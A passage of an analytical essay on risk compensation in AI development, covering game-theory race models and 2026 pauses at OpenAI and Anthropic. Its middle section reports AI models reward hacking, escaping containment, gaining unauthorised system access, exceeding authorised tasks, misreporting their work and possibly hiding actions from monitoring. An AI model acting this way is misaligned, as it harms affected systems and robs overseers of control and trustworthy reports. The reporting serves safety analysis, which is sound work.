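| 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, and that small improvements may encourage safety-conscious companies to be reckless. This does not justify recklessness. As the last two columns show, safety work helps careless companies sooner only because they start from a much worse position, and they never overtake the careful ones.

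Total risk can even rise in the SPT model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. A rise requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. In the simplified version, one such formula uses the gap between the companies instead of their shares. Suppose that, when the companies are level, extra capability raises a company's chance of winning at a rate of 25% per unit, however advanced both are. At *S* = 3, it lowers the chance of avoiding disaster at a rate of 33% per unit, so neither company takes any risk. At *S* = 5, that rate is only 20%, so both go straight to the boundary, and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 1 to 0.30.

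The web app also includes three cases where safety work does reduce risk. In the first, the safety insight doesn't scale with performance. For example, removing a danger that is the same at every level of capability gives nobody a reason to build a more capable system. In the second, only the leader becomes safer, which can also reduce risk. In the third, helping the laggard can reduce risk when the leader is already at its boundary, because the leader can't respond by going further.

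### How steep the tradeoff is

A companion model gives explicit equations for how capability affects safety. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). This produces

performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

and

safety *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ),

where *s* is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with it. The important quantity here is θ, the severity of the tradeoff. If a system has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of being safe, and the company doubles its performance without spending more on safety, then θ = 1 lowers that chance to about 82%. With θ = 0 it stays at 90%, and with θ = −1 it rises to about 95%.

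Jensen and colleagues think θ might be low or negative when only safe systems perform well in the market. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it were fast but crashed. If θ were negative, competition would improve safety, because each company would make its system safer by trying to win.

However, this is a stronger condition than a negative alignment tax. An alignment technique can improve a product while leaving θ positive, so that the next, more capable product is harder to make safe. The extra revenue then has mixed effects. Take α = β = 0.5 and a company that spends its windfall by quadrupling both budgets. The odds of safety rise by about 41% if θ = 0.5, stay the same if θ = 1, and halve if θ = 2. A company could avoid the fall by giving safety a larger share of the money, but competition discourages that. (Jensen and colleagues use the same comparison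 to work out when dearer computing power would make AI safer.)

They also distinguish performance gained through investment from performance gained through how a company uses its system. Allowing a self-driving car on city streets as well as motorways makes it more useful but harder to keep safe, even if the research behind it improved both usefulness and safety. An AI company faces the same tradeoff when it gives an agent access to more accounts and tools.

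### When the technique moves the boundary

The SPT model leaves out safety improvements that help researchers push the performance boundary outward, as many negative-tax techniques do. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges this limit and expects some risk compensation in that case, though probably less than when companies are far from the boundary. What follows is an inference from the model, not one of its published results.

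If two companies are each at their boundary, both adopt the technique because it improves their products, and both can then build something more capable. Each might prefer that neither did, but a company that stays at the old boundary will probably lose to one that moves. So both move to the new boundary unless fear of disaster stops them sooner. Risk then falls only if the technique improves safety by a larger factor than capability, as with a single developer at its boundary.

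In the simplified version, with *S* = 12 and the boundary at 3, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.61. A technique that doubles *S* and moves the boundary out by half raises the chance to 0.69. But if the technique doubles *S* and moves the boundary out fivefold, the chance falls to 0.37, because the companies stop short of the boundary when going further is too dangerous, and they again trade away every safety gain. So the paper's expectation of milder compensation near the boundary seems right for techniques that move the boundary a little, but not for those that move it a long way.

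Uneven copying could make disaster more likely. Suppose one company adopts the technique that doubles *S* and moves the boundary out by half, while its rival reproduces only the gain in capability. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 0.57, lower than before anyone had the technique. If the rival copies the safety too, the chance is 0.69. Secrecy and cheaper substitutes can therefore reverse the technique's benefit, because they let rivals match a product without matching its alignment.

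### Races between states

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two countries racing to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon, for a decisive advantage. Each country's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up every turn. A country can wait or use any version of the technology up to its own level. The most advanced version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, while the version one level down is safer because the country understands it better. A country at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. Waiting is therefore valuable, but the rival may act first.

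Each country's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, represents enmity, or how much a country hates to see its rival win. For allies, *e* might be close to 0.

In one of the researchers' examples, *e* is 0.3 and the less advanced version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it. The table shows how the countries behave when one starts ahead, in the safest outcome that is stable for both.

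| Danger each time a country uses its most advanced version | While one country leads | If the laggard catches up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above about 20% | Both wait | Both use the less advanced version |
| About 17–20% | The leader uses the less advanced version and the laggard waits | Both use the most advanced version |
| Below about 17% | Both use their most advanced version | Both use the most advanced version |

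Suppose safety research reduces the danger of the most advanced version from 21% to 16%. By the model's equations, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because both countries now use technology they would otherwise have left alone. Further research would lower the overall risk again, but it would still be slightly above 5% even if the most advanced version became almost as safe as the less advanced one. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* mentions the term "dangerous valley" for this kind of problem.

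Safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity between countries is high, because hostile countries are readier to use their most advanced AI anyway. This matches the SPT result about careless companies. Reducing enmity is still better where possible, because in this model it never increases the risk of disaster and often lowers it.

When alignment techniques spread and narrow the gap between two competing countries, the race could become safer or more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with poorly understood technology, it may gamble, and it would behave more cautiously if it caught up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak, it prefers to wait, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns with more than two countries, and when a disaster harms only the country that causes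 it.

The model fits weapons better than chatbots. It assumes that the race ends once someone wins, whereas AI companies have been releasing rival products for years. It also gives countries only three levels of knowledge, so their behaviour probably changes more abruptly than it would in reality.

### The University of Chicago model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between companies with limited resources. Each company divides its money, staff and computing power between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the chance of catastrophe. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, including companies that did not cause it.

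Adding companies makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each company then puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The same happens in the simplified version above, where going from two companies to three lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.37 to 0.14.

The Chicago model also has a critical number of companies above which they all keep racing, even though each expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

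A more hopeful result of the model is that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the simplified version with *S* = 4, both companies normally choose *C* = 2. If one binds itself to *C* = 1, its rival's best response falls to 1.56, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 0.37 to 0.53. The slower company wins less often, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The commitment has to be credible because, once the rival has slowed down, the first company would do better still by breaking its promise and raising *C* to 1.84.

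Adopting an alignment technique with a negative tax makes a company a stronger competitor, so it gives rivals no reason to relax. To give them one, the company would have to promise something that slows it down.

In the Chicago model, extra resources always bring AGI forward. When there are few companies, they can also make it safer, because each company can invest more in both speed and safety. Above the critical number of companies, they increase the risk of catastrophe. An alignment technique that attracts customers and investment could therefore reduce the risk in a concentrated industry but increase it in a crowded one, and its success may also bring in new competitors. This is again an inference, since the model doesn't include safety breakthroughs directly, and it assumes that revenue works like the resources in the model.

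### Whether rivals can agree to stop

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh point out that companies in the Chicago model decide once and can't react to each other. In their two models, companies can respond over time, and the results depend on what kind of safety progress researchers make.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. In the model, developing the technology is dangerous but using it isn't. When the companies can see each other's decisions, they stop by the time the percentage gain in profit from a further advance no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. Reducing that risk therefore makes them stop later. The table illustrates this with a gain that starts at 10% a year and falls by one percentage point each year, whatever the rival does, and a risk that stays the same every year until both companies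 stop.

| Risk of disaster per year | Years until the companies stop | Total risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 2 | 15% |
| 5% | 5 | 22% |
| 2% | 8 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | 9% |

In this example, cutting the yearly risk from 8% to 2% leaves total risk unchanged, and stopping halfway raises it. The contest in the example is an ordinary one, so Modeling Cooperation's view that total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions probably reflects the design of the SPT model. Total risk can also rise in Trammell's single-developer case and in the race between states.

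*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and restart development. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the leading system is dangerous only when it gets ahead of that knowledge. The companies race if the danger of getting ahead of safety knowledge is low and keep pace with it if the danger is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Making it less dangerous to get ahead therefore encourages racing, while faster progress in safety knowledge makes keeping pace more attractive because the companies give up less by waiting.

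Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10% a year when both advance at full speed. If safety knowledge moves at half that speed, keeping pace with it lowers their growth by 5 percentage points. In the simplest version of the model, where the danger is the same however far they get ahead of safety knowledge, both do better by keeping pace only if the yearly risk of disaster is at least 5%. If safety knowledge moves at 80% of full speed, a risk of 2% is enough. Even then, racing can remain a stable outcome, because each company may race if it expects the other to. Keeping pace is also harder when companies can hide their latest systems for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

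Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's model, a technique with a negative alignment tax should make restraint easier if it accelerates safety knowledge more than capability, and harder if most of its benefit is faster development. They don't test this, because they hold the top speed of development fixed.

### What survives across the models and how to test it

The most robust conclusion is that safety gains do the most good when competitors are already going as far as they can, and the least when fear of disaster is holding them back. Large gains are also more likely to help than small ones. Stronger competition usually increases the danger, whether it comes from more companies, more enmity or a bigger advantage for the leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats it as a familiar result that competitors underinvest in safety. The models do not show, in general, whether a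 close race is more dangerous or whether richer companies are safer.

How rivals respond depends heavily on how decisive a lead is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied races in which luck also matters, so the more capable competitor sometimes loses. In their model, when luck matters a lot, nobody gains enough from cutting corners on safety to justify the risk, and the race is perfectly safe. They think this could explain why leading labs published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the predictions of an earlier, gloomier model. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs, without testing its assumptions against real races.

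Market data could help show how decisive the race is. It is decisive if a small lead in capability brings a company most of the new customers, and less so if customers spread their spending among several similar models. But the prize that matters might be an automated AI researcher or a military advantage rather than this year's sales, in which case market shares would be a poor guide.

Researchers could measure compensation directly from records of how companies deploy their agents. For example, a safeguard might halve the rate of harmful actions from 20 per million to 10. If the company responds by letting its agents take 1.6 million actions instead of a million, the number of harmful actions falls from 20 to 16 instead of 10, so 60% of the expected benefit is lost. Researchers would need to compare this with similar products that didn't get the safeguard, because agent use is growing anyway.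 They would also need to record what the agents had permission to do, since a company can also take more risk by giving an agent access to a bank account. Even good data would cover common accidents, not the rare catastrophes in the models.

The severity of the tradeoff, θ, is harder to estimate because that would require a series of models that differ in capability but received the same safety effort. The correlations Ren and colleagues found suggest that θ may differ between kinds of safety, but only the developers know how much safety training each model in that study received.

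## Alignment failures that delayed training and releases in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work because their models had taken unauthorised actions or learned to cheat in training. Both companies then spent heavily on fixing the problem, much as AE Studio would predict. They resumed work once they thought their models were safe enough, so the fixes also helped them make further progress.

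### What the companies stopped

Anthropic's first interruption was a small one in February, when it saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of reinforcement learning, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It restarted from an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, to keep the model from learning the same habits again.

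By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, some because they rewarded cheating and others because the task was broken. It returned them to use only after fixing them.

That month Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists these moves alongside the summer's training pauses, but they came months earlier. Gizmodo notes that they began around the time Anthropic said it wouldn't release Mythos publicly. Anthropic says it made them mostly for security, because attackers had more reason to target such a capable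 model and the company's own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its controls. Most teams had finished this work by early summer.

More serious interruptions followed incidents in July. OpenAI models escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By August 31 it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring software.

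OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, but continued smaller-scale training. On August 7, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on August 28, and the company launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

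Later in September, a research model gained limited internet access without permission, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

| Company and start | What it stopped | For how long | What happened next |
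| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February | One training run | Three days of training lost | Restarted from an earlier version |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Reinstated flagged environments after fixing them |
| Anthropic, April | Most new product features | Until about early summer | Most teams returned to their usual work |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by August 31 |
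| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Launched GPT-6 Astra in early September |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on October 1 |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

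### A more persistent model that overstepped

GPT-6.1 Astra was more useful than its predecessor in one respect but less aligned. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. But OpenAI's tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

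Persistence may have caused both the improvement and the faults. A model that keeps trying gets more work done but has more chances to cross a limit that blocks its task. OpenAI had described this problem in July, after an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the behavior it had seen.

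Jain's remark suggests that, at this point, OpenAI faced a positive tax on keeping its agents within their limits. The tax may have been smaller than it looked, because if an agent's reports are unreliable, a customer has to check everything it does. As with delegated research, the extra checking can outweigh the benefit of a higher success rate. So OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve the model even though it was better at finishing hard tasks.

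### When a pause pays for itself

Before July, the failures that worry safety researchers most were largely invisible to customers, so preventing them added little to *V* in the adoption inequality. The incidents changed this by making some of those failures public and expensive. Suppose a fix lowers the chance of another serious incident from *q*₀ to *q*₁, an incident would cost the company *L*, and the fix requires a pause of *w* weeks at a cost of *D* per week. Ignoring the cost of the fix itself, a company that cares only about money pauses if

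(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *L* > *w* × *D*.

In an invented example, an incident would cost the company $3 billion, a fix would lower its probability from 30% to 10%, and each week of delay would cost $200 million. The fix is worth $600 million to the company, so it would pause for up to three weeks. If the incident would also cost other people $10 billion, a pause of up to 13 weeks would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The actual training pauses mostly lasted between 11 days and several weeks, which is consistent with companies counting only their own losses, but also with companies that cared a great deal about other people and could finish their repairs quickly.

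OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also began using its main alignment techniques, including training models to be honest about their actions, at more stages of training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a shift of resources towards safety.

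OpenAI and Anthropic introduced similar safeguards within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built monitoring that alerts staff to worrying activity and leads to a pause if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes, while Anthropic built a system that blocks suspicious actions and ends the task. This looks like the spread between competitors that AE Studio hopes for, but the companies were responding to similar incidents and may not have copied each other.

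Most of these safeguards contain a misaligned model without making it better aligned. Isolation and monitoring can even substitute for alignment, because a company that can stop bad actions has less commercial reason to remove the tendency behind them. OpenAI says these safeguards can't replace good alignment, and that it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger them. But a 20% monitoring cost also gives it a financial reason to look for cheaper containment.

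Anthropic's repairs to its training environments come closer to having a negative alignment tax, because broken tasks waste computing power and tasks that reward cheating make a model worse at its work. To find out whether such tasks also cause more dangerous behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that its models had exploited or its reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulations, this model was willing to take a long series of harmful actions to get a high score. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as badly.

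This is fairly good evidence that one repair can make a product both better and safer, because the before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the bad environments. It doesn't show how much the repairs improved Anthropic's actual models, which never trained on such a concentrated set. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

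By the autumn, OpenAI was using alignment in its marketing. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the world's most intelligent and most aligned. Its news page, *Safety*, lists a November product under the heading "aligned cybersecurity agents". OpenAI evidently expects some buyers to care about alignment, especially when they are giving an agent access to their own systems, but customers still have little way to check its claims.

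### How quickly development resumed

Both companies were holding back capability in the sense that Trammell's model requires, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI explicitly tied its return to work to better safeguards. It restarted the largest training run after putting new security requirements in place, and justified Astra's release by the protections it had added. Some smaller training runs stayed on hold because they didn't yet have clearance. The new safeguards reduced risk, and if OpenAI would have waited longer without them, they also brought forward more capable models.

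Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the alignment tests that OpenAI published. One test imitated the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. Without the safeguards used in normal service, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In tests designed to trick the models into answering prohibited cybersecurity requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

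However, Astra was also much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so a single failure could do more damage. The clean result also warrants caution because tests can miss rare failures, just as customers do, and OpenAI designed this one around a failure it already knew about. Anthropic admitted in September that its own pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed.

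After the September pause, OpenAI resumed training before outsiders had confirmed its repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted on October 1. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

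Sales continued throughout the delays. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Both launches came during the 11-day pause. In October, OpenAI made GPT-6 available to all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI claims the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It is also the company's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning it can help speed up the development of new AI (InfoCity, 2026, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

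OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for being insufficiently aligned and, less than two months later, sold GPT-6.2, which could do more to accelerate AI. Risk compensation predicts this pattern, but it doesn't prove that total risk rose, because GPT-6.2 may well be much better aligned than GPT-6.1. A fair comparison would use the two safety tests on which GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't name them. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes the version that reached ChatGPT in late November as harder to trick into ignoring its limits but slightly more likely to refuse difficult requests needlessly, which is a small positive alignment tax for honest users.

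The pauses also may not have delayed much. One commentator, who believed most of GPT-6.1's training could be done in about a week, thought they would mean little if a company could move to the next generation so quickly. But OpenAI improved its isolation and monitoring during those weeks, which should make later training safer too. A short pause that permanently improves safeguards could be worth more than a longer one that only postpones the next model.

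### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In February, before any of the summer's pauses, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the original promise covered models whose capabilities had surpassed the company's ability to control them. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This reasoning resembles the uneven-adoption argument that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead.

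An Anthropic employee who led the policy's revision wrote that it had always allowed such changes and had specifically mentioned dropping key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But many people had understood it as a binding promise to pause alone if necessary, and the employee accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic's later behaviour shows that a company can pause without having promised to. It froze changes to its training environments within about two months of the revision, then paused some of them again in the summer. But these pauses were much narrower than the old promise required. Anthropic kept most of its business running and chose what to stop and when to resume. Even the halt to new product features had no obvious effect on sales, since revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second.

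OpenAI's experience is limited evidence on whether companies that pause fall behind. After its interruptions in August and September, the company still claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on the same test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. By OpenAI's account, a few weeks of caution did not make it fall behind. But Anthropic's old promise could have required a pause of many months, and Anthropic had also interrupted some of its own training, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if one company stopped for a year while the others continued.

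Written rules seem to have influenced OpenAI's decisions. When the company concluded on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, in addition to the existing monitoring of training and tests. It also introduced an alignment test that it says can block a model from internal use. But OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the same time. Rules that a developer can change on its own help organise its staff but give competitors little assurance. In the Chicago model, rivals slow down only if they believe a company can't easily abandon its commitment.

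### Commercial, legal and political motives

Neither company's account of its pauses mentions lawsuits or investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always intended to act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. That may be true, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sales gave them a reason to release impressive products quickly, but also a reason to avoid an accident that would frighten investors.

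The clearest sign of a commercial motive is that OpenAI sets a higher standard for models that reach customers. Jain said the company wants all model development to be safe but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. Two of GPT-6.1's faults, exceeding its authority and misreporting its work, would also have annoyed paying customers. But the higher standard makes sense for safety too, because a public model runs in far more places and with far less supervision than one inside a lab. The decision seems to have been at least somewhat awkward for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its annual developer conference, though it had launched other models the previous week that it could promote there.

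Legal and political pressure was also growing. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the US congressman's website, describes lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, soon after Meta disclosed a similar incident. That month OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra. A company would want officials to see it acting responsibly whether it hoped to avoid strict new rules or sincerely wanted the officials' help.

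Publicity is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's summer pause. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. It had probably already paused its higher-risk training environments by then, since it said on August 31 that they had been out of use for several weeks. A company trying mainly to look cautious would have announced this sooner. The April freeze is even harder to explain as a response to public pressure, because it came before the July incidents. Anthropic said it acted because faulty environments were getting past its checks, which would have made its next models worse products as well as less safe.

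The public record also comes mostly from the companies, which chose what to disclose. It includes the times they paused, but not the times someone inside recommended a pause and managers decided to continue. Without those cases, nobody can estimate how large a risk must be, or how little a delay must cost, before a company pauses.

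## Research choices and rules that tilt the balance towards safety

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume. Researchers can influence the balance between safety and capability much earlier, by choosing methods that improve safety more than they improve the product. Governments can also require safeguards that would lose a company money if it adopted them alone.

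### Measuring safety against capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a two-step test for safety research. Researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety score, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs. They then check whether it also improves general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. Any such gain is a capability externality. Its effect on overall safety is uncertain, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. The method passes if it makes the model safer than the extra capability alone would have. More cautious researchers can aim for almost no gain in capability.

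For example, suppose existing models gain half a point on a safety test for every point they gain in capability. One new method adds 10 points of capability and 6 of safety, while another adds 4 points of safety and no capability. The first has the better safety score and would probably sell, but its extra capability accounts for 5 of the 6 points. It improves safety by only 1 point beyond the existing trend, compared with 4 for the second.

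Applying the test can mean splitting a safety goal into parts. For example, a more truthful model may be more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Accuracy is a capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They are also wary of training on users' preferences, as RLHF does, because users prefer smarter models.

Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require them, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. They also doubt that a well-meaning lab should race to build powerful AI first, since it can't count on keeping a large lead.

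The result of the test depends heavily on how researchers measure capability. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several academic benchmarks, but customers much preferred it. Anyone relying on those benchmarks would have concluded that RLHF had no capability externality and missed its effect on revenue. Researchers should therefore also measure what customers pay for.

The strict version of the test also conflicts with AE Studio's strategy. A company has little reason to adopt a technique that adds no capability, unless its customers value the safety itself. As a partial answer, Hendrycks and Mazeika say researchers can make safeguards cheaper and have them ready for a crisis, when governments might require them. So the test seems best suited to techniques that somebody other than the customer will demand or pay for.

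### Making the next release safer without unlocking a riskier one

A method can pass this test and still increase risk if the developer responds by building something more dangerous. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell therefore advises researchers to look for work that greatly improves the safety of a medium-capability system that its developer would deploy anyway, but adds little to the safety of a more capable system that the developer is afraid to deploy.

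In the earlier example from his model, with *k* = 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 for every system led the developer to triple capability, and the chance of survival fell from 0.61 to 0.47. If a technique instead doubles *S* only for systems up to *C* = 1, the level the developer had already chosen, anything more capable is as dangerous as before. The developer therefore stays at *C* = 1, and the chance of survival rises to 0.78. A fix for a known weakness in one product is probably closer to this second case than a general method for controlling autonomous agents is.

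Trammell also prefers safety measures that developers will take a long time to offset, and ones that work better than developers think. The second preference is hard to act on, because a developer has to know about a technique to use it. A reader of his post suggested a more practical version, which is to tell people when a project has reduced risk by less than they believe.

There are good reasons not to follow this advice too closely. Trammell points out that companies already work on the systems they are about to release, so outside help may replace their own efforts, while systems that are years away get less attention. If nobody has worked out how to make those later systems safe by the time they arrive, the earlier gain will have been temporary.

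### Public money and the dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the Safeguards*, by Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, advises governments and charities that fund alignment research to choose work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much it increases the usefulness of AI. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness, and a grant adds little if a company would have done the work anyway. Better candidates include making AI systems averse to gaining power, and deliberately creating small examples of the most worrying failures so that researchers can study them.

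This advice is harder to apply than it sounds. Some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with its examples, and researchers who want to advance capabilities can describe their work as alignment to get a grant. The paper suggests that applicants explain how their project reduces risk and that critics then attack the explanation. The best opportunities may also run out, which would leave a funder with a large budget supporting work that does more for usefulness.

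Even well-chosen research can leave a system in what the paper calls a dangerous valley, where it is safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but too dangerous for everyone else. This can happen without any increase in capability, because other people bear most of the harm.

Suppose a system would earn its developer $2 billion and bring its users another $2 billion in benefits, but a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion and the world as a whole $200 billion. The developer gains from deployment if the risk of catastrophe is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. If alignment research lowers the risk from 30% to 10%, the developer therefore deploys the system, at an expected loss to society of $16 billion. If the research lowers the risk to 1%, society has an expected gain of $2 billion.

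*Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends licensing, which would let a regulator block deployments that carry more risk than society accepts. In this example, the regulator would refuse a licence if the risk were above 2%. The paper also mentions a "windfall clause", under which developers would redistribute part of any extremely large profits. If the developer had to give up half of its $2 billion, it would deploy only below a 10% risk, which would narrow the valley but not close it. Licensing closes the valley only if the regulator can estimate the risk, and the paper warns that regulators can also make the wrong deployment decision.

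The paper also warns that alignment work can create a false sense of security. It suggests that Microsoft's failure to make Sydney better behaved with RLHF may have been good for the world, because the chatbot alerted people to alignment problems without doing much harm. It calls for researchers to make clear when a technique might stop working on more capable systems, and for outside experts to check developers' claims, but it doesn't recommend leaving products broken.

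### Whether to keep dual-use findings private

Some findings could both reduce risk and help people build more capable AI. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may help detect deception. But Poli and colleagues, who worked on models that can handle longer texts, wrote that their research "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability work.

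*Safeguarding the Safeguards* suggests that researchers consider sharing such findings only with people who work on safeguards. National AI safety institutes could pass the information between them. This could delay the capability gain while letting the labs that train the largest models use the safety part of the finding.

The paper also argues that secrecy will probably often be the wrong choice, because it conflicts with the norms of open science and makes it harder for others to check a finding or build on it. Its benefit is also limited. If product engineers would make the same discovery six months later, secrecy delays the capability gain by at most six months, and outside safety researchers can't use the finding during that time. Secrecy probably makes most sense for a finding that would greatly speed up capability research, that few people are close to discovering, and that only a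 handful of labs need for safety.

### Rules that bind every company

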